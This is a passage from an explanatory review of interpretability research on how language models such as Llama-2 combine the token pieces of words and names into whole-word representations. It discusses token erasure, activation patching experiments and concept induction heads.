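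**Patchscopes** avoids that limit by using the model itself to decode the hidden state, as in the earlier "unhappiness" example. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of the embedding of X. This second run doesn't include the original text, so the answer has to come from the vector, the prompt and what the model learned in training.

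### Words in Llama-2

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether hidden states differ between real words and meaningless ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its usual place, so "ing" still came at the end. A classifier labelled each new hidden state using the four most similar ones in its training data.

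At the last token, the classifier's accuracy in the first layers was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. It rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and reached 89% at layer 13. The classifier's mistakes included treating "Unitarianism" as gibberish and "nonwith" as a word.

The model might instead be recognizing tokens that often occur together. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the next-to-last token of longer words, such as the "h" in "un", "h", "appiness", and accuracy reached only 61%. This result makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model has processed the whole sequence only at the last token, so a signal for a familiar sequence would also be strongest there.

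The classifier separates words from nonwords without identifying any particular word. For that, Kaplan and colleagues took words that have a token of their own, such as "cats", and split them into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". They checked whether the logit lens returned "cats" at "ts". They also tried words with typos, and used Patchscopes for words that the tokenizer always splits:

| Input | Method | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered at some layer |
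|---|---|---|---|
| one-token words, split artificially | logit lens | over 80% | 93.2% |
| one-token words with a typo | logit lens | about 40% | 66% |
| words that always take several tokens | Patchscopes | 64% | 77.4% |

Luck can't explain the logit lens results, because there were 32,000 possible answers. Removing the 100 tokens of text before each word, which could have helped the model guess it, lowered recovery only slightly. Trends were similar in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B.

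The Patchscopes result is more surprising because the model was never trained to take a layer 5 hidden state as input. The remaining 22.6% of multi-token words could not be recovered from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's internal vocabulary may lack them. Alternatively, the hidden state may hold the word in a form that the input layer can't use.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher version of the split-word test on three models from 2024. They fed in multiple-choice questions one character at a time and looked for the original tokens in the hidden states. At the best layer, they recovered 96–97% of the tokens in Gemma-2-9B, 56–71% in Llama-3.2-3B and 51–55% in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the question set.

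The scoring was more lenient than in the earlier study, since a token counted as recovered if it was among the five best matches at any position in the text. In Qwen, recovery fell from 86% for two-character tokens to 39% for those with five or more characters. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found that twelve models from eight families merge split words. Its method also needs words that have their own token, so it can't test the rarer words that tokenizers always split.

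### Names, and what the reading model adds

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, include a useful control for the possibility that a vector merely lists a name's tokens. They took names from news text and tried to get the model to regenerate each one from a single vector. They trained one extra input vector to serve as the instruction to write out the name, instead of using a written prompt. As the control, they trained new instruction vectors for random three-token sequences from the same text.

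| What Phi-2 received | Written out exactly |
|---|---|
| embedding of the name's last token | 33% |
| average of the embeddings of all the name's tokens | 51% |
| hidden state at the name's last token, middle layers | 64% |
| the same hidden state and the original text | 93% |
| hidden state at the end of a random three-token sequence | 9% |

Names were recovered far more often than random sequences (64% against 9%), which suggests that hidden states do not simply list the recent tokens. But the first row shows that this gap overstates how much the vector holds. The embedding of the last token contains nothing about the earlier ones, yet a third of the names were recovered from it. Some of these were single tokens (13% of the names, by another model's tokenizer). For the others, the model must have guessed the beginning from the end, since it can complete a familiar name, unlike a random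 sequence, from partial information.

In one error, Phi-2 wrote "Yangon" for "Rangoon", another name for the same city, so the vector seems to identify the place rather than the spelling. In another, it wrote "GLIS" for "IGLS", as if it had the letters without their order. How often a name appears in a large text collection mattered more than its length in tokens. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token does not, in general, hold the entire name. When the text is available, the model can use the vector to find the name and copy it.

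A vector that is good for spelling out a name isn't necessarily the best representation of what the name refers to. Averaging the hidden states over all of a name's tokens made the name easier to regenerate from the vector, but made related facts, such as the country a landmark is in, harder to derive.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show how much the reading model's own knowledge can distort the result. They trained a model on biographies of invented people, then had a reading model that had not seen the biographies interpret its hidden states. Using Patchscopes, the reading model recovered none of the facts. When only the reading model had learned about the people, it still gave the correct answer 24% to 50% of the time, although lenient scoring probably inflated these figures.

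Kaplan and colleagues used the same model to produce and read the vectors, so there was no such mismatch in knowledge. The model could still have completed words from partial information, but that probably isn't the main reason for their 64% result, because recovery began to rise quickly only around layers 3 and 4, even though the last piece is available from the start.

### The pieces become hard to read

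Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probe for the previous token should output "Star".

At most positions, the probes for current and previous tokens kept working, though their accuracy declined gradually over the layers. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. Feucht and colleagues call this **token erasure**. It seems to affect only tokens within the same name or word. When a name was a single token, the probes could still identify the word before it almost every time.

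A shortage of names in the probes' training data seems unlikely to have caused the drop. The first and middle tokens of the same names showed no comparable drop, and the names were about as rare in the training text as the other test sequences.

### The erasure score

If erasure marks the end of a lexical unit, one could use it to list the units a model knows. Feucht and colleagues defined a score for any sequence of *n* tokens. Let *D*(*t*, *u*) be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe at token *t* gives to the correct token *u*. Then

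score = [*D*(last token, itself) + Σ ± *D*(*t*, *u*)] / (1 + 2*n*)

The sum covers every token *t* in the sequence and the two tokens before each. The sign is plus if *u* belongs to the sequence and minus if it comes before it. Llama-2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". Suppose the text is "went to Calgary" and the drops are as follows (the numbers are invented, and all other drops are 0):

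| Probe at | Token to name | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| "ary" | "ary" | 0.6 |
| "ary" | "g" | 0.8 |
| "ary" | "Cal" | 0.7 |
| "g" | "Cal" | 0.3 |
| "g" | "to" | 0.1 |
| "Cal" | "went" | 0.1 |

For "Calgary", the first four drops count as positive and the last two as negative, so the score is 2.2/7, or 0.31. The fragment "gary" scores 0.06, because the lost information about "Cal" is subtracted. "To Calgary" scores 0.27, because the extra word adds little erasure and increases the divisor.

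To divide up a document, the algorithm scores every possible sequence and accepts the highest. It then works down the list, skipping anything that overlaps a sequence it has already accepted, until it has covered the whole text. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the best sequences in Llama-2 were "dramatic" and "twists", while ", and fast whole" came near the bottom. The researchers ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles and kept the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once:

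| | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences recovered | 1,808 | 892 |
| Share that are multi-token words or names | 44.9% | 5% |
| Share of the articles' multi-token words recovered | 1.6% | 0.1% |

For Llama-2, this is about 550 of roughly 35,000 words. Some of the rest occurred only once, so the algorithm could not have listed them. Recall fell to 0.2% or 0.3% when the researchers used any of four other layers instead of layer 9.

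Llama-3 has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so it needs to combine fewer pieces into words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its internal vocabulary therefore consists more of longer expressions. "Gold medalists" and "by per capita income" fit this idea, but the list also contains "are brownish" and "its population was". They can't tell whether a surprising entry is a real unit or an error, because they have no independent record of what the model stores.

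The score increases with erasure, but also when the tokens before the word become easier to read between layers 1 and 9. The loss of a two-token word's own pieces can add at most 2/5, or 0.4, to its score, but "storm", which Llama-2 splits in two, scored 0.72. By the formula, the other 0.32 or more must come from the tokens *before* the word.

### From erasure to an implicit vocabulary

The two 2024 studies together show that "erased" information is often still present in the hidden states. When Patchscopes was applied to vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2, where it worked best, the model regenerated all the pieces of most words. The erasure probes' accuracy at identifying those pieces drops in the early layers of the same model.

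A mathematical result also casts doubt on complete deletion. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that under common conditions two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same hidden state at the last token. Large-scale tests on GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models found no exceptions.

This is a weak guarantee, because even a tiny difference between two hidden states satisfies it. Nikolaou and colleagues can efficiently recover a text from the hidden states at all its positions, but they leave recovery from a single hidden state to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. The pieces could therefore still be present in principle even if later layers can't use them.

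A change of format explains both results. If the hidden state at "astern" holds a vector for "northeastern" and no separate record of "he", a linear probe can answer "he" only if it has learned that the word contains "he". The probes had 428,000 training examples for 32,000 possible answers, about 13 per answer, and most of the test sequences never appeared in the training text. The model has had far more training and can still spell the word. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails at one position, the information may still be present elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

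This explanation fits the idea of an implicit vocabulary, but it doesn't require the model to have stored "northeastern". The model could compute a new vector from the pieces each time by a general rule, and the probes would fail in the same way. Testing the probes on plausible names of fictional towns would help separate the two possibilities, since the model can't have stored those names. If their pieces became just as hard to read, that would suggest erasure happens when the model combines tokens rather than when it looks them up. Feucht and colleagues studied only known names.

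Common names are easier to regenerate than rare ones, and shuffled tokens produce different hidden states from real words. Both findings favour the idea that models store whole words and names. Kaplan and colleagues also report signs that the MLP layers supply the word. But a general rule for combining tokens might also work better on familiar words and names.

The pieces might also fade because they become less useful for prediction. In the middle of "northeastern", the model uses the earlier pieces to predict the next one. After the last piece, it has to predict a new word, and the spelling matters much less. For known names, early layers also gather facts about the name at the last token, which could make the pieces harder for a probe to pick out.

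*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that fading affects tokens in general, not just names and words. Tokens are easiest to identify in the earliest layers, but the paper suggests that their influence may persist after a linear probe can no longer identify them.

The low recall also weakens the argument for a vocabulary. Erasure in Llama-2 is clear when averaged over 80,606 last tokens of multi-token words, which is reasonable evidence that the model treats completed words and names differently. But the signal is too unreliable for individual words to show which ones are in the model's vocabulary. Patchscopes recovered 77% of multi-token words at some layer of Llama-2, while the erasure list included 1.6%. The two studies sampled words differently, but the gap is so large that a word's absence from the list is no evidence that the model lacks it.

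### Readable information that the model may not use

Even a perfect reading of a word from a hidden state does not show whether later layers use that word. Patchscopes shows that the model can use the hidden state when prompted to repeat a word, but this is a different task from understanding the original sentence.

The character-level experiments by Yang and colleagues show that recovering more words from a model's hidden states doesn't necessarily mean the model performs better. On one set of science questions, they recovered 54% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-7B, and splitting the text into characters lowered its accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. They recovered 70% in Llama-3.2-3B, but its accuracy fell by 35.8 points. The models differ in size and training, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

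To test directly whether the model uses the readable word, Yang and colleagues removed the part of each hidden state that pointed towards the word's vector in the output matrix. Accuracy fell substantially when they began removing it in the early layers, but hardly at all when they began in the late layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were readable in the early layers, but removing those words caused most of the drop in accuracy. Most of the others became readable only later, when removing them made little difference to the answers.

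## How early layers combine the pieces of a word

The hidden state at a word's last piece can represent the whole word only if attention brings in information about the earlier pieces. An MLP can then combine this information with the last piece. Researchers first noticed signs of this in individual neurons. More recent studies change one part of the computation at a time to find out what it contributes.

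### Neurons that respond to compound words

A neuron in an MLP is one of the numbers that come out of its nonlinear function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "de-tokenization" for the way early layers combine the pieces of a word, in *Softmax Linear Units*, an article in the online Transformer Circuits Thread. They trained transformers with a modified nonlinear function to make neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers, they found neurons that fire on the last token of a word or compound, such as one that fires on "ing" after "Trend". Some neurons in late layers do the opposite and help the model write a word piece by piece. For example, one fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers".

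These were informal examples, and the researchers made almost no progress with early neurons in ordinary models. They also judged neurons by the texts that activate them most strongly, a method they later trusted less.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such neurons in the Pythia family of ordinary language models. They chose 21 compounds, including "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different together than apart. They found many neurons that fired on a compound but not when either of its words was paired with a different word.

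On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

A neuron like this can't identify a compound alone, but several can do it together. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fire on "social security" and also on other things. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination in the data. For example, suppose each neuron outputs 1 for "social security" and 2 for a different phrase of its own, for which the other two output 0. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and only 2 for each of the other phrases.

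A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a different combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works well for compounds because only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so the representations of two compounds never interfere there.

Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights. In theory, neurons used this way should have large input weights and large negative biases, and this pattern was strongest in the early layers. The −1 in the toy neuron max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) is such a bias, and it keeps the neuron at zero until both words are present. The probes showed that neurons distinguish compounds, but not that later layers depend on those neurons.

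Neurons may become more specialized as models grow. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted how many different tokens account for 95% of a neuron's activations. In the lower half of the largest models, one to five tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. The paper counted single tokens, so its results don't show that these neurons respond to combinations.

### How attention finds the other piece

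To combine "sap" and "iens" into "sapiens", an attention head at "iens" has to attend strongly to "sap". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) showed that one can partly predict such attention from the weights of GPT-2's first layer, without running the model.

GPT-2's input at each position is the sum of a token vector *e* and a position vector *p*. Apart from normalization, a head's score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is

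score = (*e*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ) *W* (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ) + *b* (*e*ⱼ + *p*ⱼ)

where training has fixed *W* and *b*. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, *e*ᵢ*We*ⱼ, depends only on the two tokens, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary.

For "iens", head 7 gave its highest value to "sap" out of all 50,257 tokens. "Al", which completes "Aliens", came second. For "Jackson", the top tokens included "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Another head linked "tarian" to "Liber". The researchers measured how well each head's ranking picked out the tokens that often come just before a given token in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while four of the 12 heads scored below 0.5. One of those, head 1, mostly favours copies of the current token, which doesn't help join different pieces.

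The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, so head 7 tends to attend to tokens that are both close and likely partners. In real text, its attention concentrated on the nearest tokens, as predicted from the weights. Head 1's attention didn't match the prediction from position alone.

This analysis covers which tokens a head attends to, but not what the MLP does with the result. It also doesn't explain what reduces this attention when a word is already a single token and doesn't need merging, a gap that Kamoda and colleagues point out.

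Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in Llama-2-7B, comparing the second piece of 5,571 two-token words with single-token words. In layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, the second piece attended far more to the first piece than single-token words did to the token before them. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less. The model therefore seems to take in information from the first piece in early layers and then mostly stop attending to it.

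### Testing the process by intervention

Attention weights alone don't show that the model needs this exchange. Lad and colleagues deleted layers and found that removing the first one ruins a model's predictions, while removing a middle layer usually has little effect. But the first layer does more than combine the pieces of words, so the damage may have other causes.

In a more targeted test within their character-by-character experiments, Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the characters of each original token in the first five layers. This reduced the number of tokens recoverable from the hidden states in all three models. Blocking this attention from an early layer onwards also lowered accuracy much more than blocking it from a later layer. Their mask affected every head, so they could not tell which heads matter.

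**Activation patching** can test individual components. The researcher runs the model on a source input and a target input, copies one component's output from the source run into the same place in the target run, and lets the target run continue. If the target run's result moves towards the source run's, the copied output carried information that affected the result.

Busigin and Pinter used patching to study how Llama-2-7B combines the pieces of a word. They artificially split 8,933 English words that each have their own token, so "table" became "ta" and "ble". They could then compare the hidden state at "ble" with the one the model computes for the intact token "table".

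They call the similarity between the two **canonicity**. It is the cosine similarity of the hidden states after layer 30, the second-to-last of the model's 32 layers. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The model is also more likely to predict the same next token as it would for the intact word when a split has higher canonicity. Its top predictions matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. For example, splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" leads to nearly the same predictions as the intact word, but after "advance" and "d" the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

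### Separating attention from the MLP

Some splits merge much better than others. Busigin and Pinter paired a good split with a bad one that shares a piece with it:

| | Same second piece | Same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Good split (canonicity) | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) |
| Bad split (canonicity) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) |
| Number of pairs | 6,409 | 6,254 |
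| Gap closed by layer 1 attention | 53% | 1% |
| Gap closed by layer 1 MLP | less than 28% | 53% |

Layer 1 is the second layer because numbering starts at 0. The researchers patched from the good split into the bad one at the second piece, and measured how similar the result was to the good split's intact word. In the first setting, the similarity to words like "poor" averaged 0.44 before patching, 0.69 after patching attention, and 0.91 in the good split itself. Patching attention therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44)/(0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap.

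In this setting, both runs have "or" in the second position, so any difference at that position must come from attention. Attention in layer 1 closed more of the gap than any other single component.

When the first piece is the same, attention copies almost the same information in both runs. Its outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so there was little difference for patching to transfer. The 1% therefore means that attention can't explain why "folder" merges well and "food" doesn't, though attention may still be necessary for "folder". The layer 1 MLP can explain about half of the difference.

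From these results, Busigin and Pinter infer a two-stage mechanism in which attention brings a signal from the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second. The evidence for the attention stage is very clear. The MLP result is harder to interpret, because the MLP output at "lder" may partly encode which piece is there. Copying that output into "food" would then help to produce "folder" even if the MLP had not combined the two pieces.

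As a control, they patched in the MLP output from an unrelated word, which closed only 12% of the gap. But that word usually also had a different last piece. A better control would use another word that ends in "lder", such as "holder". If that moved "food" towards "folder" as much as the original patch did, the copied output would mostly carry information about the last piece.

The first setting offers some reassurance. There the second piece is identical, yet patching an MLP still closed up to 28% of the gap, in layer 2. MLP outputs must therefore also depend on the first piece. One could test directly whether they do more than add up the two pieces by applying the interaction formula to the MLP's output *M*:

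*M*("fo", "lder") − *M*("fo", "or") − *M*("po", "lder") + *M*("po", "or")

The result is zero if the MLP only adds a contribution from each piece. Busigin and Pinter don't report this calculation.

Both patches changed the model's predictions as well as its hidden states. The attention patch raised agreement with the good word's top next token from 3.5% to 27.6%, and the MLP patch raised it from 1.9% to 26.8%. Patches from unrelated words had almost no effect on this measure.

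Layer 1 attention also matters much more within words than between them. Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs and 50.8% for split words.

### What the attention heads pass on

Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. The joint effect is 15 percentage points more than the sum of the two separate effects, so the heads interact in the same sense as input words do.

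The effect came from the vectors that the attention heads copy from the first piece. Patching the heads' attention patterns made almost no difference, which is consistent with the experiment's design because the first piece is always one position back and only its identity changes.

These vectors align only weakly with the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. The alignment is still real, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. How far the three heads push towards the word correlates moderately with whether the merge succeeds (0.52). Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a nudge that the MLP uses to assemble the word.

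### Longer words

They also split words into up to six pieces, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion" for "anticipation". To measure how many layers a merge takes, they patched the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, until the patch closed 80% of the gap. Two-piece words reached this point at layer 2, three-piece words at layer 5, and six-piece words just one layer later, at layer 6.

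The middle pieces help by passing information along. To test this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states at the middle pieces of a good split with those from a bad one. The middle tokens were the same in both splits, so any damage had to come from information the middle pieces had picked up from earlier ones.

Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and the next piece mattered about one layer later. Replacing all the middle pieces at once reduced canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. The reduction in five-piece words was 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from replacing each piece alone, so the other pieces partly compensate when only one is replaced.

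### Twelve models

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families, but the number of layers varied widely. The table shows the layer at which a patch first closed 80% of the gap in six of them:

| Model | Position encoding | 2 pieces | 3 pieces | 4 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
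| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT2-XL | learned | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | learned | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The number of layers a model takes to merge the pieces of a word varies with how it represents token positions. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score depends directly on the distance between tokens. ALiBi subtracts a larger penalty from the score as the distance grows. With learned positions, the model adds a trained vector for each absolute position, and attention heads have to compute the distance from these vectors. For two-piece words, merging takes 1 to 5 layers in the rotary models and 5 to 10 in those with learned positions.

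Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a rotary model can pick out the previous token sharply and copy from it in one step, but they haven't tested this explanation. Model size, training data and tokenizer don't separate the rotary models from the others. For example, GPT-J-6B (rotary) and GPT-Neo-1.3B (learned position embeddings) share their training data and tokenizer, but patching the hidden state at layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J and 4% in GPT-Neo. GPT-J is also much larger, so training two models that differ only in position encoding would be a better test.

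In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, the same patch closed only 2.3%. Kamoda and colleagues found heads in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 that link pieces of words, so linking the pieces early evidently doesn't mean that the model finishes merging them early.

In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state at layer 2 already predicts whether a merge will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the direction from the average hidden state of bad splits to that of good ones, and scored new words by how far their hidden states lay along it. A randomly chosen good split scored higher than a bad one 94% of the time, and 91% of the time when they applied the same direction to new words in Wikipedia sentences. Both figures leave out the middle 60% of splits, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

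### Does the MLP retrieve words or compose them?

Kaplan and colleagues think MLPs retrieve whole words from an inner lexicon. They decoded each MLP's update to the hidden state at a word's last piece. For 85% of the words they evaluated, they could decode the full word from an update before they could decode it from the hidden state.

The idea that MLPs store things comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the output of an MLP with ReLU, leaving out a constant, as

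output = Σ max(0, *x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Each neuron compares the hidden state *x* with its key *k*ᵢ and adds its value *v*ᵢ in proportion to the match. Graduate students in natural language processing examined 160 keys from a 16-layer model and found a recognizable pattern in the texts that activated each one. In the lower layers, these texts often just ended in the same word.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the MLP updates matter. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then zeroed the updates that pointed to the full word. Recovery of the word dropped sharply, while removing the same share of randomly chosen updates had little or no effect.

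This is weaker evidence for a lexicon than it looks. The researchers removed the updates that pointed to "eating" and checked whether the hidden state still pointed to it, so a large drop is unsurprising. The test words also all ended in "ing", "ion" or "est", and a general rule could build many of them from their parts without storing each one.

Busigin and Pinter prefer continuous composition. When they set the layer 1 MLP output at the second piece to zero, canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. When they multiplied the output by factors from 0 to 4, canonicity rose smoothly up to a factor of 1, the normal setting, and then declined. They argue that the absence of a threshold or step rules out discrete retrieval.

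It doesn't, because they scaled the output after the MLP had already computed it. Suppose the MLP is a perfect lookup table that adds the stored vector (0, 1) whenever it recognizes "poor". If the hidden state was (1, 0) and the intact word points in the direction (1, 1), scaling the stored vector gives:

| Factor | Hidden state | Cosine similarity to "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.95 |
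| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.95 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | 0.86 |

The curve rises and falls smoothly, although the table either matches the word or doesn't. The experiment suggests that the signal doesn't have to cross a threshold to affect later layers, but this is uncertain because an average over many words can hide thresholds that differ from word to word.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft" and do not claim that retrieval is discrete. In their account, several vectors combine to form a word, and the same word may be stored in more than one layer. Geva and colleagues likewise found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value vector.

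A standard MLP can also be designed as a memory. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated an MLP's weights directly from a set of facts, without training, and a transformer block could then use the MLP to recall those facts. Multiplying this MLP's output by a factor would scale a retrieved fact just as smoothly.

The two accounts are probably closer than they seem. No general rule could produce the meaning of "poor" from "po" and "or", so the weights must store some association between the spelling and the meaning. But the model can't simply have memorized the sequence "po", "or" as a word, because Llama-2's tokenizer normally keeps "poor" whole, so that split would rarely, if ever, have appeared in training. A plausible compromise is that the pieces supply spelling information, which the model combines to identify a word it has already learned.

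Researchers still dispute whether each word has its own separable record in the weights. An editing experiment could test this by making the smallest change to the early MLPs that stops "po" and "or" from merging into "poor", then checking whether the pieces of other words still merge. If only "poor" failed, that would favour a separate record, but if many words with "po" or "or" failed too, a shared rule would be more likely. The edit would have to target a combination of neurons, since disabling whole neurons would also damage the unrelated phrases that share them.

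Comparing words like "eating" with words like "poor" would also help. The model might compute the first kind by rule and look up the second, in which case both groups of researchers would be partly right.

### Rare words and names

Canonicity requires an intact token for comparison, so Busigin and Pinter had to leave out rare words, technical terms and most names. These are the words whose pieces a model has to merge in ordinary use, and it is unknown whether the same two stages handle them.

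There is some evidence for the first stage. Kaplan and colleagues' attention comparison used natural two-token words, and head 7 in GPT-2 links the parts of names such as "Peter Jackson" as well as pieces of words. For the MLP stage, researchers would need another point of comparison, or a test of whether the model can use the merged word correctly.

Such a test would help with common words too, because a split word with low canonicity may still work if the model represents it in a different but usable form. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge this possibility, and their results are consistent with it. Even in the fifth with the lowest canonicity, the model's next prediction matched its prediction for the intact word about a quarter of the time.

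## Does later computation reuse the merged representation?

A hidden state that represents a whole word only helps a model if later layers use it. Copying is a good place to look for such use, because to repeat or translate an earlier word, a model needs attention heads that move information about it to the current position. Researchers can find these heads, see which tokens they attend to, and test which tasks the model fails without them.

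### Copying one token at a time

The usual explanation of copying is the induction head. If a text contains token A followed by B, and later A again, an induction head at the second A makes B more likely as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes two steps. A head in one layer copies information about A into the hidden state at B. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A uses this information to attend to B. This takes two layers because B and the second A initially have no information in common.

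Suppose a tokenizer splits the bird name "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word appears again, induction heads copy "ax" after "w" and then "wing" after "ax". They can copy nonsense just as well, since they only have to match tokens. Translation is harder because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In an example from the dual-route study by Feucht and colleagues, "potatoes" is two tokens in English and four in French.

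### Heads that copy whole words

The study takes its name from a theory of reading, in which one route turns letters into sounds and another goes straight from the written word to its meaning. People who lose the first route can misread a word as one with a related meaning. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht and colleagues suspected that language models also have two routes, and searched four models for "concept induction heads", which would copy a whole word at once.

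The first half of their test prompt is a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing". The second half repeats the random tokens and then gives only "w". In a corrupted version, the first half consists of different random tokens, so the model has nothing useful to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w", patched it from the intact run into the corrupted run, and measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w".

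The researchers call "ax" the "next-next" token because it comes two tokens after the patched position. A head that copies one token at a time would only copy "w", which is already in the prompt. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably passed on information about the rest of the word. A head's concept copying score is the average increase in the next-next token's probability across 1,024 names. For ordinary induction heads, which the researchers call token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of names and measured the probability of the first one.

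Mostly different heads scored high on the two measures. Concept heads were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. As a control, the researchers also measured effects for the second token of random sequences. The largest were at most a third of the largest for names, so concept heads don't seem to copy arbitrary strings of tokens.

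This control has the same weakness as the random sequences in Morand and colleagues' test, because only a familiar name can be guessed from a hint. The score doesn't show that the head carries the complete word, because a head that passed on only "some kind of bird" could also make "ax" more likely after "w".

The heads' attention patterns strengthen the case for reuse. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Across the model's heads, concept copying scores correlated with attention to the last token of a name (0.44), and token copying scores with attention to the next token to be copied (0.63). Patchscopes can also recover whole words from the last token. Some heads attended to both positions, and Feucht and colleagues suggest that these may copy the next "thing", whether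 a token or a word.

### What fails without these heads

To see what each kind of head is for, the researchers gave the models lists of ten words, each followed by a second list to complete. The second list could be a translation, a list of synonyms or antonyms, or a copy. They disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with their average outputs on unrelated text. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

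| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | copying fails |

General damage can't explain either result, because each set of heads is needed for a task that the model can still do without the other set. The model can still copy English words after either set is removed, which suggests that the two routes are redundant for ordinary copying, much like the members of an OR interaction.

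With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. When asked to repeat a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, it kept most of the meaning but dropped "not without pleasure" and changed the order of the phrases. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line version. These are selected examples, but they are hard to explain if the models copy only tokens.

Another experiment tested whether concept heads carry a word's meaning or its form. The researchers patched the outputs of the top 80 concept heads, about 8% of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads, from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then tended to translate the Spanish prompt's word into Chinese. If the Spanish word meant "child", for example, the model output the Chinese word for "child". Patching a different set of heads, called function vector heads, changed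 the output language but kept the concept.

This is the clearest evidence so far that later computation uses word-level representations. A list of Spanish tokens would be little help in writing a Chinese word unless later layers could translate it. The evidence that the heads depend on *merging* is weaker. On single-token words, removing concept heads still hurt translation more than copying, although the difference was smaller. Concept heads therefore seem to carry word meanings in general, including those that come from merged words. The results for token heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9b than in the other three models.

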